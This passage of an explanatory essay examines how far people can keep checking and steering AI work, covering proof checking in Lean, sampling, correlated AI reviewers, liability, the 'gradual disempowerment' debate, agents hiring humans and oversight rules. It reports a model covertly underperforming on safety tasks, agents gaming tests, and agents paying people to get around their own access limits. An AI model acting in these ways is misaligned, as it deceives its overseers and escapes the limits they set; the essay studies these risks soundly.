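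The firm could also hire more solicitors. At £40 an hour, each check costs £10 and brings in £19 on average, since the solicitor discards one summary in 20. Hiring is profitable until the wage reaches £76 an hour, so checking capacity stays fixed only where qualified people are scarce. Catalini, Hui and Wu expect that scarcity, partly because automation removes the junior work in which people learn to check. They also point out that experts' pay may rise faster than their speed. If a solicitor works twice as fast for three times the pay, each check costs 50% more.

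The model goes on to suppose that unchecked agents drift away from what people want:

$$\dot\tau=(1-\tau)\,T_{nm}-\tau\,\eta\,\Delta m_+,\qquad \tau^{*}=\frac{T_{nm}}{T_{nm}+\eta\,\Delta m_+}.$$

$T_{nm}$ is the share of human time spent on steering and checking, *η* is the speed of drift, and $\Delta m_+$ is the measurability gap, or zero if the gap is negative. The second formula gives the level at which *τ* settles. With *η* = 1 and a gap of 0.4, *τ* settles at 0.2 if people spend a tenth of their time on oversight, and at 0.56 if they spend half. These figures only illustrate how the formula behaves. Catalini, Hui and Wu assume the law of drift rather than estimate it, and a model whose developers fix its behaviour before release need not drift in this way.

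### Proofs that a computer can check

The whole argument assumes that checking is slow human work, and mathematics is the best place to test that. No mathematician can personally verify every result they build on, which the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck". To get round it, mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof as code in the programming language Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms of logic.

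In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to read. The next day the non-profit that develops Lean ran the code through Lean's checker and announced "full confidence" in it, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The checker could have a bug, so programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another.

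Machines now also turn proofs into Lean code, which used to take people a great deal of time. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to solve a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, and that formalising and verifying the solution took another 17 hours. Agents at the start-up Axiom Math converted a reference work of roughly 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of checked code, according to Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*. Checking on this scale needs computing power, which Catalini, Hui and Wu expect to be plentiful.

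The method also works for software. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used file-compression program, into Lean and then proved the code correct for every possible input. Tests would have shown only that it worked on the inputs tried.

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 includes results with and without such checks. The company gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. About 45 per cent of the papers came with Lean code, and Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gives 42 per cent for the main results.

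The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had broken an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. The company also revised 14 more, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said its own audit had found the problems. A kernel rejects any complete proof that relies on a wrong sign, but readers have to find such errors themselves in results without code. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expected most of the results to be right or repairable, but thought some of the proofs without code would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

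Some mathematicians now wait for a computer to check their proofs before they publish. Tristan Buckmaster released three results with checked proofs and held back a fourth because Lean, a proof-checking program, had not finished verifying it, according to Computational Complexity (2026).

### What the checker leaves to people

A kernel checks that a proof proves its statement. Somebody still has to check that the statement is the intended one, which *AI for Mathematics* calls "semantic review". For example, a theorem about a compression program might state that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original. A program that copies every file unchanged satisfies this but saves no space. A theorem can also be true only because no object can meet all its conditions.

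This part of the work doesn't grow with the proof. A mathematician checking a proof of the Riemann hypothesis has to read the same statement and definitions whether the proof is 100 lines long or 17 million. This saves a lot of work, but it requires a statement exact enough to write as code. The solicitor could perhaps state exactly that a summary must list every right of way in the deed, but she could not state exactly that it must mention whatever this buyer would want to know.

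A proof check also does not show whether a result matters. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of OpenAI's manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, Infobae reports. Another mathematician found even the abstracts, which filled about 40 pages, overwhelming to go through. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions and suggested that the model had generated them. OpenAI did not answer when *Scientific American* asked about this. If the model did generate them, people had delegated part of the choice of problems, and the mathematicians reading the results were the first to judge whether those problems were worth solving.

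Other mathematicians asked whether anybody could learn from the proofs, and one could not follow the manuscript on a favourite problem. More than 8,000 mathematicians had signed a statement criticising OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement in September, partly for leaving no time to cite earlier work properly. Correct code does not make a proof easier to learn from or ensure that earlier work is properly cited.

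Catalini, Hui and Wu answer the mathematical case by classing proofs as "easy verification". More generally, their model counts any check a machine can perform as ordinary execution, not verification. The claim that verification takes human time is therefore partly true by definition, and the useful question is how much checking is left for people. In mathematics, the amount is small for each result but large for 722 results at once. In strategy or law, it may be most of the work.

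### Sampling and tests

When people cannot check everything, they can check a random sample. If the solicitor checks 100 of the 1,000 summaries at random and finds no faults, she can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 per cent are faulty, because a higher rate would very probably have shown up in the sample. If one in 20 were faulty, she would find about five and could estimate that roughly 45 remained, but she would not know which ones. Sampling is therefore a good way to estimate how common faults are, but a poor way to find a rare one. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding a single faulty summary among 1,000, she would have to read 950.

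A checker does better if she knows where faults are likely. If half the faults are in the 100 summaries that deal with farmland, checking those 100 removes 25 faults instead of five. Checking a sample for errors can still miss work that is merely worse than it should be. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, describes OpenAI's November 2026 report that one of its models did weaker work on some tasks without disclosing it.

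One person can check many pieces of work with a test written in advance. If the solicitor spends five of her hours writing a program that compares each summary with the land registry's list of rights of way, the test takes 18 seconds of her time for each of 1,000 summaries, and less if she uses it again the next week. Writing the test first also makes her decide what a good summary contains before she reads a fluent one, much like the designs that make people think before they see an AI's advice.

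A test catches only the failures its author thought of, and agents may learn to pass it without doing the work, as many of Vaid's did. The solicitor should set aside some hours to read whole summaries, because otherwise she will never see the faults her program doesn't look for.

### Reviewers with the same blind spots

A firm might instead give the reading to other AI systems. In the model of Catalini, Hui and Wu, this changes the cost of verifying to

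$$c_H^{*}(i)=\min\left(\frac{w\,t_{fb}(i)}{S_{nm}},\ \frac{\xi}{K_C}\right),$$

where *ξ* is the amount of computing a review takes. As computing power grows, the second term falls towards zero and every task appears affordable to check. They warn that a reviewer with the same weaknesses as the system it reviews will miss the same errors, so they multiply the speed of drift by a "correlation penalty" much larger than 1. The firm's records would show more verified work while the work itself got worse.

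Extra reviewers help much less if they share a blind spot. Suppose each of three reviewers misses 10 per cent of faults. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same fault only once in 1,000 times (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Now suppose that none of them can see a certain kind of fault, which makes up 8 per cent of the total, and that they miss the others independently, so that each still misses 10 per cent overall. Just over 8 per cent of faults then get past all three. If 50 of 1,000 summaries are faulty, one reviewer lets through five on average, three independent reviewers almost none, and three reviewers with a shared blind spot about four.

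Evidence from language models is closer to the second case. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, but voting could not identify which. If 15 independent voters were each right three times in four, their majority would be right about 98 per cent of the time.

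Buying AI reviewers from different companies helps less than it might seem to, because their models can make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), more accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four were wrong on six of them, and the models tended to give their shared wrong answers with high confidence. The comparison is small, and at least one of its results was not statistically significant.

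In these experiments, models answered the same questions. A reviewer sees the finished work and may find errors more easily, so the size of the correlation penalty for real reviews is unknown. A firm can still take shared errors into account when choosing reviewers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer, among the cases in which at least one of them is wrong. A pair with a low score makes a better writer and reviewer than a pair with a high score, even if the second pair is more accurate on average.

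The most independent checks use a completely different method. Lean's kernel applies fixed rules of logic and does not depend on the text used to train Claude. The laboratory test of OpenAI's proteins and the carrier's scans of the warehouse's parcels are independent in the same way. Where no such check exists, one person carefully reading a few summaries may add more assurance than a tenth AI reviewer.

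### Who pays for a missed error

So far the firm has checked as much as its solicitor had time for, but whether it wants to check depends on who bears the £1,000 of harm. Buyers may not discover a missing right of way for years, and few may claim. If the firm pays only a tenth of the harm, a faulty summary costs it £100, and a check saves it 0.05 × £100, or £5, on average. The check costs £10, so the firm skips it even when it has only 100 summaries and a solicitor with spare time. In the model's terms, *B* is £5 and the task is in the runaway risk zone.

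If the law makes the firm pay the full £1,000, releasing an unchecked summary loses £31 on average. A checked summary brings in £19, so the firm will pay up to that much for a check. *B* has risen above the £10 cost, which puts the task in the safe industrial zone, although the agents and the solicitor have not changed.

Catalini, Hui and Wu give a second reason why firms left to themselves check too little. Each firm's checking produces tools and precedents that other firms can use, so the firm pays the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit. They expect liability to change what AI companies sell. A company with enough money and good records could insure the result of an agent's work, and customers would pay more for the guarantee than for the agent. They also expect the best human checkers to end up at those companies, which would leave smaller firms with weaker checks.

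Liability does not give experts more time to check work, and at first it may only keep unchecked work off the market. It also works only if someone can trace the harm to its source. For example, a buyer might try to build a garage 12 years after the purchase and find that the neighbours have a right to walk across the site. The buyer may have trouble showing that a summary was at fault, or finding the firm that issued it.

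## Will people go on setting the goals?

The solicitor can refuse any summary, and the woman in Leeds can cancel her trip. In both cases a person decides what the machines' work is for. Licklider expected this to hold "at least in the early years" and did not explain what would follow. Drexler gave reasons in 2019 to expect it to last, arguing that competition gives leaders little incentive to hand strategic decisions to machines, even machines that decide better than they do.

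### Why leaders might keep control

Drexler conceded at the outset that competition would push people into letting machines make many decisions directly, because deciding slowly often means losing when a system guides a missile, trades shares or steers a vehicle. He called such decisions tactical. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and play out over months or years, and people may disagree about what counts as a good result, so the quality of a strategy matters more than how fast somebody approves it. His example was American nuclear strategy, which planners have revised over decades but which provides for an overwhelming counterstrike at short notice.

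He also argued that a system able to make excellent decisions could suggest excellent options instead. Software can leave out any option that another one beats on every count. Suppose overtime in the warehouse would cost £1,500 a month, use up the packers' evenings and leave 50 orders late each week, while a second collection would cost £1,200 and leave 40 late. The software can drop overtime, but it can't use the same method to choose between the second collection and a slower delivery promise, which is free but annoys customers. The manager makes that choice and still benefits from almost all of the machine's skill.

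Drexler expected senior people to want to keep their authority. Handing over a decision is riskier the more important it is, and the benefit shrinks because the machine already supplies the options. He thought leaders would give up control only if somebody removed them, perhaps because more powerful people had stopped trusting them.

### Can leaders afford to wait?

A pause to choose a plan matters less the longer the plan stays useful. If a board takes two days to choose a plan that lasts a year, the company is waiting for about half of one per cent of the time. If events make the plan out of date every week, the company is waiting for 29 per cent of the time.

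Drexler expected surprises that call for very fast strategic rethinking to be rare, especially among leaders who already have superb advice. In an emergency, a leader could choose by instinct from a list of good options, or rely on a strategy approved in advance that gives machines wide latitude. But rivals whose machines plan without waiting for anyone can make a plan go out of date sooner. Advance approval also has the weakness that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield found in contracts, which is that nobody can foresee every situation. Nuclear planners can list the main kinds of attack, but a company that tries to list everything its competitors might do will leave most cases to the machine's interpretation of what the company wants.

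Tactical decisions can also add up to a strategy. If a retailer's pricing program cuts prices by 1 per cent every day in response to a rival, prices will be 26 per cent lower after a month, and the retailer will have become a discount shop without its board deciding that it should.

People have argued about these pressures in online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues on how people could lose influence over society step by step. One participant wrote that once machines can simulate a meeting in seconds, spending hours or weeks on a real one will be "organizational suicide". A supporter of the paper's argument imagined two rival groups of people and AI systems. The first group asks its AI to make the group as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The second asks for the same, on condition that its people stay in charge. The supporter expected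 that if only the more powerful group survived, the first group would win and its people would lose control of it.

A critic replied that the condition need not be much of a disadvantage. If AI systems reliably do what their users want, which researchers call alignment, the careful group's AI can compete just as hard. It only has to set aside a tiny share of its resources to keep people alive, and let them decide later what to do with the rest. If the systems are not yet reliable, the careful group must spend time making them so. Suppose it is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind its rival to three months ahead, and it spends one month on safety work that succeeds half the time. It stays ahead in a third of cases, so it wins with its people in control one time in six, compared with one time in two if it had no need for caution.

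The two sides disagree about whether a careful group would face this delay once or with every new generation of AI. The critic expected that one successful effort would produce AI systems that help keep later ones reliable. If every generation instead required the same month of delay, and the rivals started level each time, the careful group would get through three generations only once in 216 attempts. Drexler's confidence about strategic decisions depends on the critic being right, or on rivals agreeing to slow down together.

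### Who writes the list of options?

A person who chooses from a list depends on whoever wrote it. The warehouse software might find hundreds of remedies, none of them better than another in every respect, and the manager has time to read about only three of them. Which three she sees may affect the result more than which one she picks. Drexler's rule is to score advice by what would happen if the client accepted it. This removes the reward for persuasion but does not settle which good options to show.

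Competition for users may also bring back the reward for persuasion, as Drexler warned. He expected that as the technology advanced, the leading concern would be people using AI to deceive others on a huge scale, for profit or power.

Even an honest adviser can change what a person wants. One participant in the discussion of the 2025 paper pointed out that when an action has a good consequence and a bad one, the person's preference will depend on which one the assistant draws attention to. Either way, the assistant has followed the person's wishes. The same participant proposed, half seriously, a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", under which a system built to satisfy people's preferences cannot supply wisdom they lack. For example, officials might face a rule against testing people for a new disease. If half of them ask their assistants how to change it, and the other half ask how to follow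 it to the letter and avoid embarrassment, the rule may well survive.

A developer could build an assistant that tries to make its users wiser by giving more weight to wishes they would still hold after reflection. The developer would be deciding which of a person's wishes count for more. That might be good, but it would move part of the goal-setting from the user to the developer.

People may also hand over decisions because machines predict their choices well. Suppose a manager accepts the software's top recommendation 97 times in 100. She will be tempted to let it act and tell her afterwards, which Agrawal and colleagues showed can be sensible for a manager with limited attention. She keeps formal authority, but the software takes over real authority for most choices. Drexler expected leaders to hold on to decisions as long as they lacked "high confidence" that machines would consistently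 choose as people would prefer. Each correct prediction raises that confidence, so his argument weakens as machines get better at doing what people want. The remaining reason to keep deciding is the wish to decide for oneself, as with parents who would rather choose their child's name than have a program guess it correctly.

### When institutions stop needing people

Drexler's argument is about senior decision-makers, who could keep all their authority while everyone else lost influence over the goals of governments and companies. Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose influence without a coup, a sudden jump in AI ability or any machine that seeks power.

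"Gradual Disempowerment" notes that economies, governments and cultures have served people tolerably well, and argues that this has depended on people being necessary. Firms pay wages because they need workers. Governments depend on taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Customs and beliefs survive only if people adopt them and pass them on, so a belief that ruins its followers tends to die out. AI can make economies, governments and cultures less dependent on people.

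| | What it has needed from people | What AI could supply instead | What people would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour and everyday decisions | Automated work and management | Wages, and the power to stop working |
| State | Taxes on wages, officials, soldiers and consent | Taxes on machine output, automated administration and policing | A means of putting pressure on the government |
| Culture | Artists, friends, teachers and audiences | Machine-made entertainment and companionship | Influence over which ideas spread |

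Suppose a government gets 70 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages. A general strike threatens most of its income, so ministers have a strong reason to avoid one. If machines come to do most of the work and wage taxes supply only 10 per cent of revenue, a general strike threatens only that tenth. Ministers may still care about the strikers, and voters may still remove them, but they have lost one practical reason to listen. The paper also discusses states that live on oil revenue, which are a partial precedent because they too can fund themselves without taxing their citizens much.

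Each decision to replace a person with a machine can make sense to whoever makes it. A firm replaces a clerk because software is cheaper, and an official uses an AI system to draft a regulation because it drafts well. The resulting losses of income and influence reinforce one another. People with less income have less political influence, and a government that depends on them less may do less to protect their income. Machine-made culture may lead them to see the arrangement as natural. Kulveit and colleagues argue that past some point this would be effectively irreversible, because people would no longer be able to force a change.

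### People still own things

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic objects that the economic argument for gradual disempowerment leaves out property. If machines do all the work, income goes to their owners, who are people. Even if AI systems earned wages, developers could produce more of them so quickly that competition would push wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. People with money would remain the customers for culture, so creators would still have a reason to please them. The critic also sees little reason why the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would compete until they lost power, with truthful advisers to warn them.

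On this view, the likely result is extreme concentration of power among a few people. The critic guessed that everyone losing power, with alignment solved, was about a tenth as likely as that concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Another participant in the online discussion estimated a chance of about 40 per cent, but for a much broader category of outcomes that included concentrated power and the loss of democracy. The guesses do not conflict, and neither is based on data.

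The reply about property is persuasive against the claim that all people would lose control. But only some people would still be setting the goals, and the reply does little to reassure those who own no machines. In Restrepo's model, likewise, labour's share of income falls towards zero while the owners of computing power take the rest.

*Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, written by one of the paper's authors without the others' endorsement, argues that such replies tend to move the problem somewhere else. When the concern is that people may lose their economic power, critics answer that the state will redistribute income. When it is that the state may no longer need its citizens, they answer that democratic culture will hold it to account. When it is that culture may drift too, they look for a solution in economics or government. Each answer is reasonable alone, but the economy,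 the state and culture all depend on people being needed, so they could weaken together.

The critic also tried to make the best case for the paper, and found it more convincing than expected. In this scenario, about 20 companies compete at the frontier of AI, and hundreds more adapt their systems for particular markets. The systems don't seek power, but they pursue some aims of their own. People who hand them more control get ahead of their neighbours, and come to believe that this is fine, even if an AI wants to do something as pointless as filling a warehouse with paperclips. Assistants that warn about the long run lose customers to those that don't. A shrinking minority of careful investors keeps some control. Each step gives someone a larger share of what people still control, but reduces the total.

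Another participant still wanted to know how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and why no politician could win by promising to feed people before building monuments to AI. One author thought the first safeguard to fail would probably be AI systems' lack of legal rights. If the law let them own property, the reply that people own everything would no longer hold.

### Whose adviser is it?

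Several critics make the simpler objection that people whose AI systems serve them faithfully can ask those systems where society is heading and what to do about it. They argue that ordinary self-interest is enough to make leaders drop a policy once they learn it will cause them to lose power.

*Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* replies that this view imagines each person running a faithful assistant of their own. Companies and governments build the most capable systems and decide what those systems serve. By the time anybody has a superhuman adviser, weaker AI systems will already have changed the institutions that build it. In the online discussion, one of the paper's authors gave the example of a government that deploys a very capable system while officials quarrel over whether its basic instructions should favour world peace or the national interest. The instructions become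 a muddle of both, and rival factions keep editing them. The system ends up serving the growth of one power structure, although nobody outside that structure chose this.

The same author accepted that aligning machines with their designers' intentions might be enough, and thought the main question was how hard it would be for rivals to coordinate. People might be fine if coordination is easy, but if it is hard, they might knowingly walk into the trap.

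One proposed remedy is to give people more say over whom the adviser serves. In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, Greenblatt (2025) suggests that governments require AI developers to let outside firms adjust their models for customers. Competing firms could then adapt the same model to different people's interests, without the security risks of the developer publishing it in full. This addresses who instructs the adviser, but does not help people who prefer an adviser that flatters them.

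*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises the more basic question of whether handing decisions to a reliable AI would be a loss at all, since people can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and a wise machine might serve them better than they serve themselves. It compares human leaders in such a world to a ten-year-old with power over big decisions. That comparison is fair for choices that depend on forecasting, where a better forecaster does better by everyone's standards. It is weaker for choices about whose interests come first, because a child's guardians answer to other adults, while people would have nobody else to appeal to if the machine's judgement proved wrong.

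### Resistance

In the sociological critique *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition, with feedback loops that only make things worse. In real societies, Jedlička argues, people who feel threatened organise, and they may reverse a trend or split a country. Jedlička borrows the military historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it.

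Jedlička adds that people act on what they expect, so a rumour that a bank will fail can start a run that ruins a sound bank. Similarly, fear of losing control to AI could cause serious conflict before any machine can take control. He calls this kind of disruption a "social singularity", and thinks the most serious ones may come from these expectations as well as from advanced AI itself.

This is a good reason to doubt any smooth forecast, whether of human decline or of Drexler's orderly division of labour, but it does not show that resistance would succeed. Strikes, boycotts and refusals to serve work best while employers and governments need the people who take part, so early opposition has a better chance than late opposition. The critic in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* preferred to wait, because a gradual problem gives people time to understand it. Whether waiting is wise depends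 on whether people would notice the problem before they lost their means of resistance.

### When machines give people tasks

Machines can also hand out work without setting its purpose. Ride-hailing and delivery companies have used software this way for years, a practice researchers call algorithmic management. The software offers a driver a trip, sets the fare, tracks the route and uses customers' ratings to decide who keeps getting work. Executives choose what the software rewards, so people still set the goals, but the driver takes orders from it and may be unable to dispute its decisions with a person.

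*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a survey of research up to the end of August, describes how AI agents now often delegate to people. An agent in the middle of a job may ask a person for missing information, a password, a physical action or a decision between two conflicting policies. It may also need someone to accept responsibility. Zhu and Cai call this escalation, because the person helps with one step and does not take over the job.

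Two technical standards let software request input from people. The Model Context Protocol, which connects AI applications to tools and data, lets a tool send a user a structured question, which they can answer, reject or cancel. Agent2Agent, a standard for passing tasks between agents, lets a task pause until somebody provides more input. Zhu and Cai found no general protocol for recruiting and paying people across institutions, prioritising their tasks and checking their work.

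Marketplaces have begun to let software agents hire people. On RentAHuman, an agent can search for people, advertise a paid task, accept an applicant, check evidence that the person did the work and release the payment. In a February 2026 study of 303 tasks on the site, Zhu and Cai attributed 99 (32.7 per cent) to the channels that software uses. That may overstate how many tasks agents devised themselves, since a person can write a script that uses the same channels. The study also covers only one site at one time.

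The content of the tasks is more worrying than their number. The researchers found requests involving credential fraud, impersonation, reconnaissance, social media manipulation and ways round identity checks. Zhu and Cai point out that an agent can get past its own technical limits by paying for physical presence or for access that depends on a human identity. Limits on access were the strongest protection in the warehouse and in Leeds. An agent that cannot enter a building may still be able to pay someone to photograph the inside, who need not know what the pictures are for.

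The person who takes such a task may be three steps away from whoever wanted it done. To keep a person in charge of the purpose, the marketplace would have to record who sent the agent and how much it may spend, and workers would need enough information to refuse. Zhu and Cai also want rules on consent, prohibited tasks and disputes. They warn that approval requests can fail too, because a request may arrive after the decision that mattered, and people who receive too many get used to saying yes.

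### What the rules reserve for people

Some proposals would stop developers from building systems that could replace human goal-setters. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, argued that governments should prevent developers from combining high intelligence, broad generality and high autonomy in one system. Developers could still build powerful tools with one or two of these properties. He proposed limits on the computing power developers may use, and heavier legal liability for systems that come close to combining all three.

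Aguirre's proposal binds nobody unless governments adopt it. If Branwen is right that agents outperform tools, a country that adopts it alone gives its rivals an advantage, so the proposal needs wide agreement among countries. It has also become harder to carry out, because general models already complete research tasks that would take a person several hours, and customers would notice if a government took that ability away.

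The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their outputs, and stop them. The overseer must also be able to guard against automation bias. For certain systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data, two people must generally confirm a match before anybody acts on it. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

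These duties protect a person's ability to intervene in particular decisions, but they do not require that the person have time to do so, and they let the company that uses the software decide its purpose. A 2024 EU directive on platform work sets a more definite rule, requiring a human being to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the rule into national law. A company can still give one employee 500 closures to approve in an afternoon, but each worker whose account is closed at least has a person who is responsible for the decision.

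On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always retain control over AI systems. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims for an international agreement:

- AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly.
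- Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks.
- AI should serve the public, including science and medicine, and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

The aim about control covers watching and stepping in, which Drexler called monitoring. Its phrase "what we want" leaves open who "we" are, although Burnham added that elected governments should shape AI's future.

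Burnham relied on a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which said that AI that improves itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The institute also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. If machines start to design their successors at machine speed, strategic decisions about AI itself could become as urgent as Drexler's tactical ones. Keeping people in control would then require methods that nobody has yet shown to work.

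Burnham's call does not bind anyone yet. He wants leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" at their summit on 27–28 November 2027 (date from IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, 2026). He admitted that the world could not wait that long to act. In the meantime, he has asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing. The institute plans to publish draft standards before the G20's next meeting in Miami.

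The G20's agreements on AI have not bound its members. *The G20’s Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) examined 71 of the group's documents from 2016 to 2024 and found that none described AI governance as a race or competition. The principles G20 members adopted in 2019 called for a "human-centered" approach but were explicitly non-binding. *India's message clear, trade should be trusted* (Mohan, 2025) reports that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, proposed a global AI compact with effective human oversight at the 2025 summit in Johannesburg. The United States boycotted that summit, and the other leaders adopted their declaration over its objections. They could adopt a compact on human control the same way in Manchester, but it would then not include the United States, whose government has the most direct authority over Anthropic and OpenAI.

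## Does delegating work weaken a person's skills?

Rules that reserve a decision for a person depend on that person still knowing how to make it. But an overseer who has left that kind of work to a machine for years may have forgotten how, or may never have learned. Researchers have begun to test whether this happens, but most of their experiments last less than an hour, so they provide little direct evidence about the effects of delegating for years.

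Delegating mental work to a machine is a form of cognitive offloading, the use of something outside the head to reduce mental effort. People have long done this with shopping lists, diaries and calculators, often without harm. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues point out in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) that offloading can free a person to concentrate on something more important, and that the harm depends on which work the person hands over. An engineer loses little by leaving long division to a calculator, but a child who is supposed to be learning it misses the practice. Deskilling means losing a skill, or failing to acquire it, because a machine does the work that would have exercised it.

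### Lost, never learned or briefly out of reach

Suppose the AI agents that summarise title deeds for a law firm stop working for a week, and the staff have to read the deeds themselves. One solicitor used to find every right of way but now misses some, because she has lost the skill after two years of approving summaries. A trainee who joined after the firm adopted the agents misses more, because he has never read a deed from start to finish and so never acquired the skill. Another solicitor is slow and careless on Monday, when she keeps looking for a summary that isn't there, but is back to her old standard by Wednesday.

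When people do badly just after an AI tool is taken away, a single test cannot show whether they have lost a skill, never acquired it, or only need time to adjust. To show that someone has lost a skill, researchers need that person's earlier unaided results. They also need results from similar people who kept working without AI, because the work may have become harder in the meantime. To show that AI stops people acquiring a skill, they need to randomly assign beginners to learn with or without it and then test everyone unaided. To rule out a brief adjustment, they need to test people more than once after taking the tool away.

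*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines a "skilling effect" for such comparisons. Let $U_t(\text{AI})$ be people's average unaided performance at time *t* after repeated help from AI, and $U_t(\text{none})$ what it would have been had they never had that help. Then

$$\lambda_t = U_t(\text{AI}) - U_t(\text{none}).$$

A negative value suggests deskilling, and a positive one suggests that people have learned from using AI. The measure does not distinguish between losing a skill and never acquiring it.

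| | Score at the start | Unaided score after six months with AI | Score after six months without AI | *λ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 50 | 60 | 80 | −20 |
| Experienced solicitors | 95 | 75 | 95 | −20 |

The trainees with AI improved more slowly than they would have without it, while the experienced solicitors got worse. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which is about medical training, uses "de-skilling" only for a decline like the solicitors'. It describes this as the easiest kind of harm to notice and correct, because earlier test results reveal the decline and a hospital can bring back the practice that AI displaced. The harm is harder to notice in trainees who were never good at a skill, because they have no better earlier results for comparison.

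### Fifteen minutes with an assistant

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with American adults recruited online. In the first, people worked through 15 fraction problems. Half had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with the solutions, so typing "answer?" was enough to get one. The researchers removed it without warning after the 12th problem. A control group did all 15 unaided. The second experiment repeated this with a test of easy fractions at the start, and the third used reading comprehension questions. Each session took about 13 to 15 minutes.

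The table shows the gap between the groups' results on the final three problems in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual scores vary.

| Task | People analysed | Solved after AI help | Solved by control group | Gap | Skipped (AI group, control group) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 0.45 | 20%, 11% |
| Fractions with a first test | 585 | 71% | 77% | 0.20 | 10%, 7% |
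| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 0.42 | 8%, 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with an assistant could meet that threshold without understanding fractions. The rule removed 26 per cent of the control group and only 3 per cent of the AI group, which left more weak participants in the AI group. With a fairer rule in the second experiment, the gap in the share of problems solved fell from 17 percentage points to six, and the difference in skipped problems could have been due to chance.

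The remaining gap is unlikely to be a lost skill, because people don't forget fractions in 15 minutes. The control group had practised on 11 more problems, which would have helped. The AI group also seems to have tried less hard after getting answers so easily. There was no penalty for a wrong answer and pay did not depend on the score, so people who skipped a problem were choosing not to attempt it. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes working alone feel like more effort. They tested people only in the minutes after removing the AI, so nobody knows whether the reluctance lasted even a few hours.

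In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had used the assistant mainly to get answers, and they solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as the control group, and the few who had ignored the assistant solved 89 per cent. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so these groups may have differed in ability from the start. They did equally well on the first test, but its three easy problems were only a crude measure of ability.

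### Learning something new

Beginners have more to lose by delegating a task, since doing it may be how they learn. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the full solution. All then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (0.74 standard deviations) and did not complete the tasks significantly faster.

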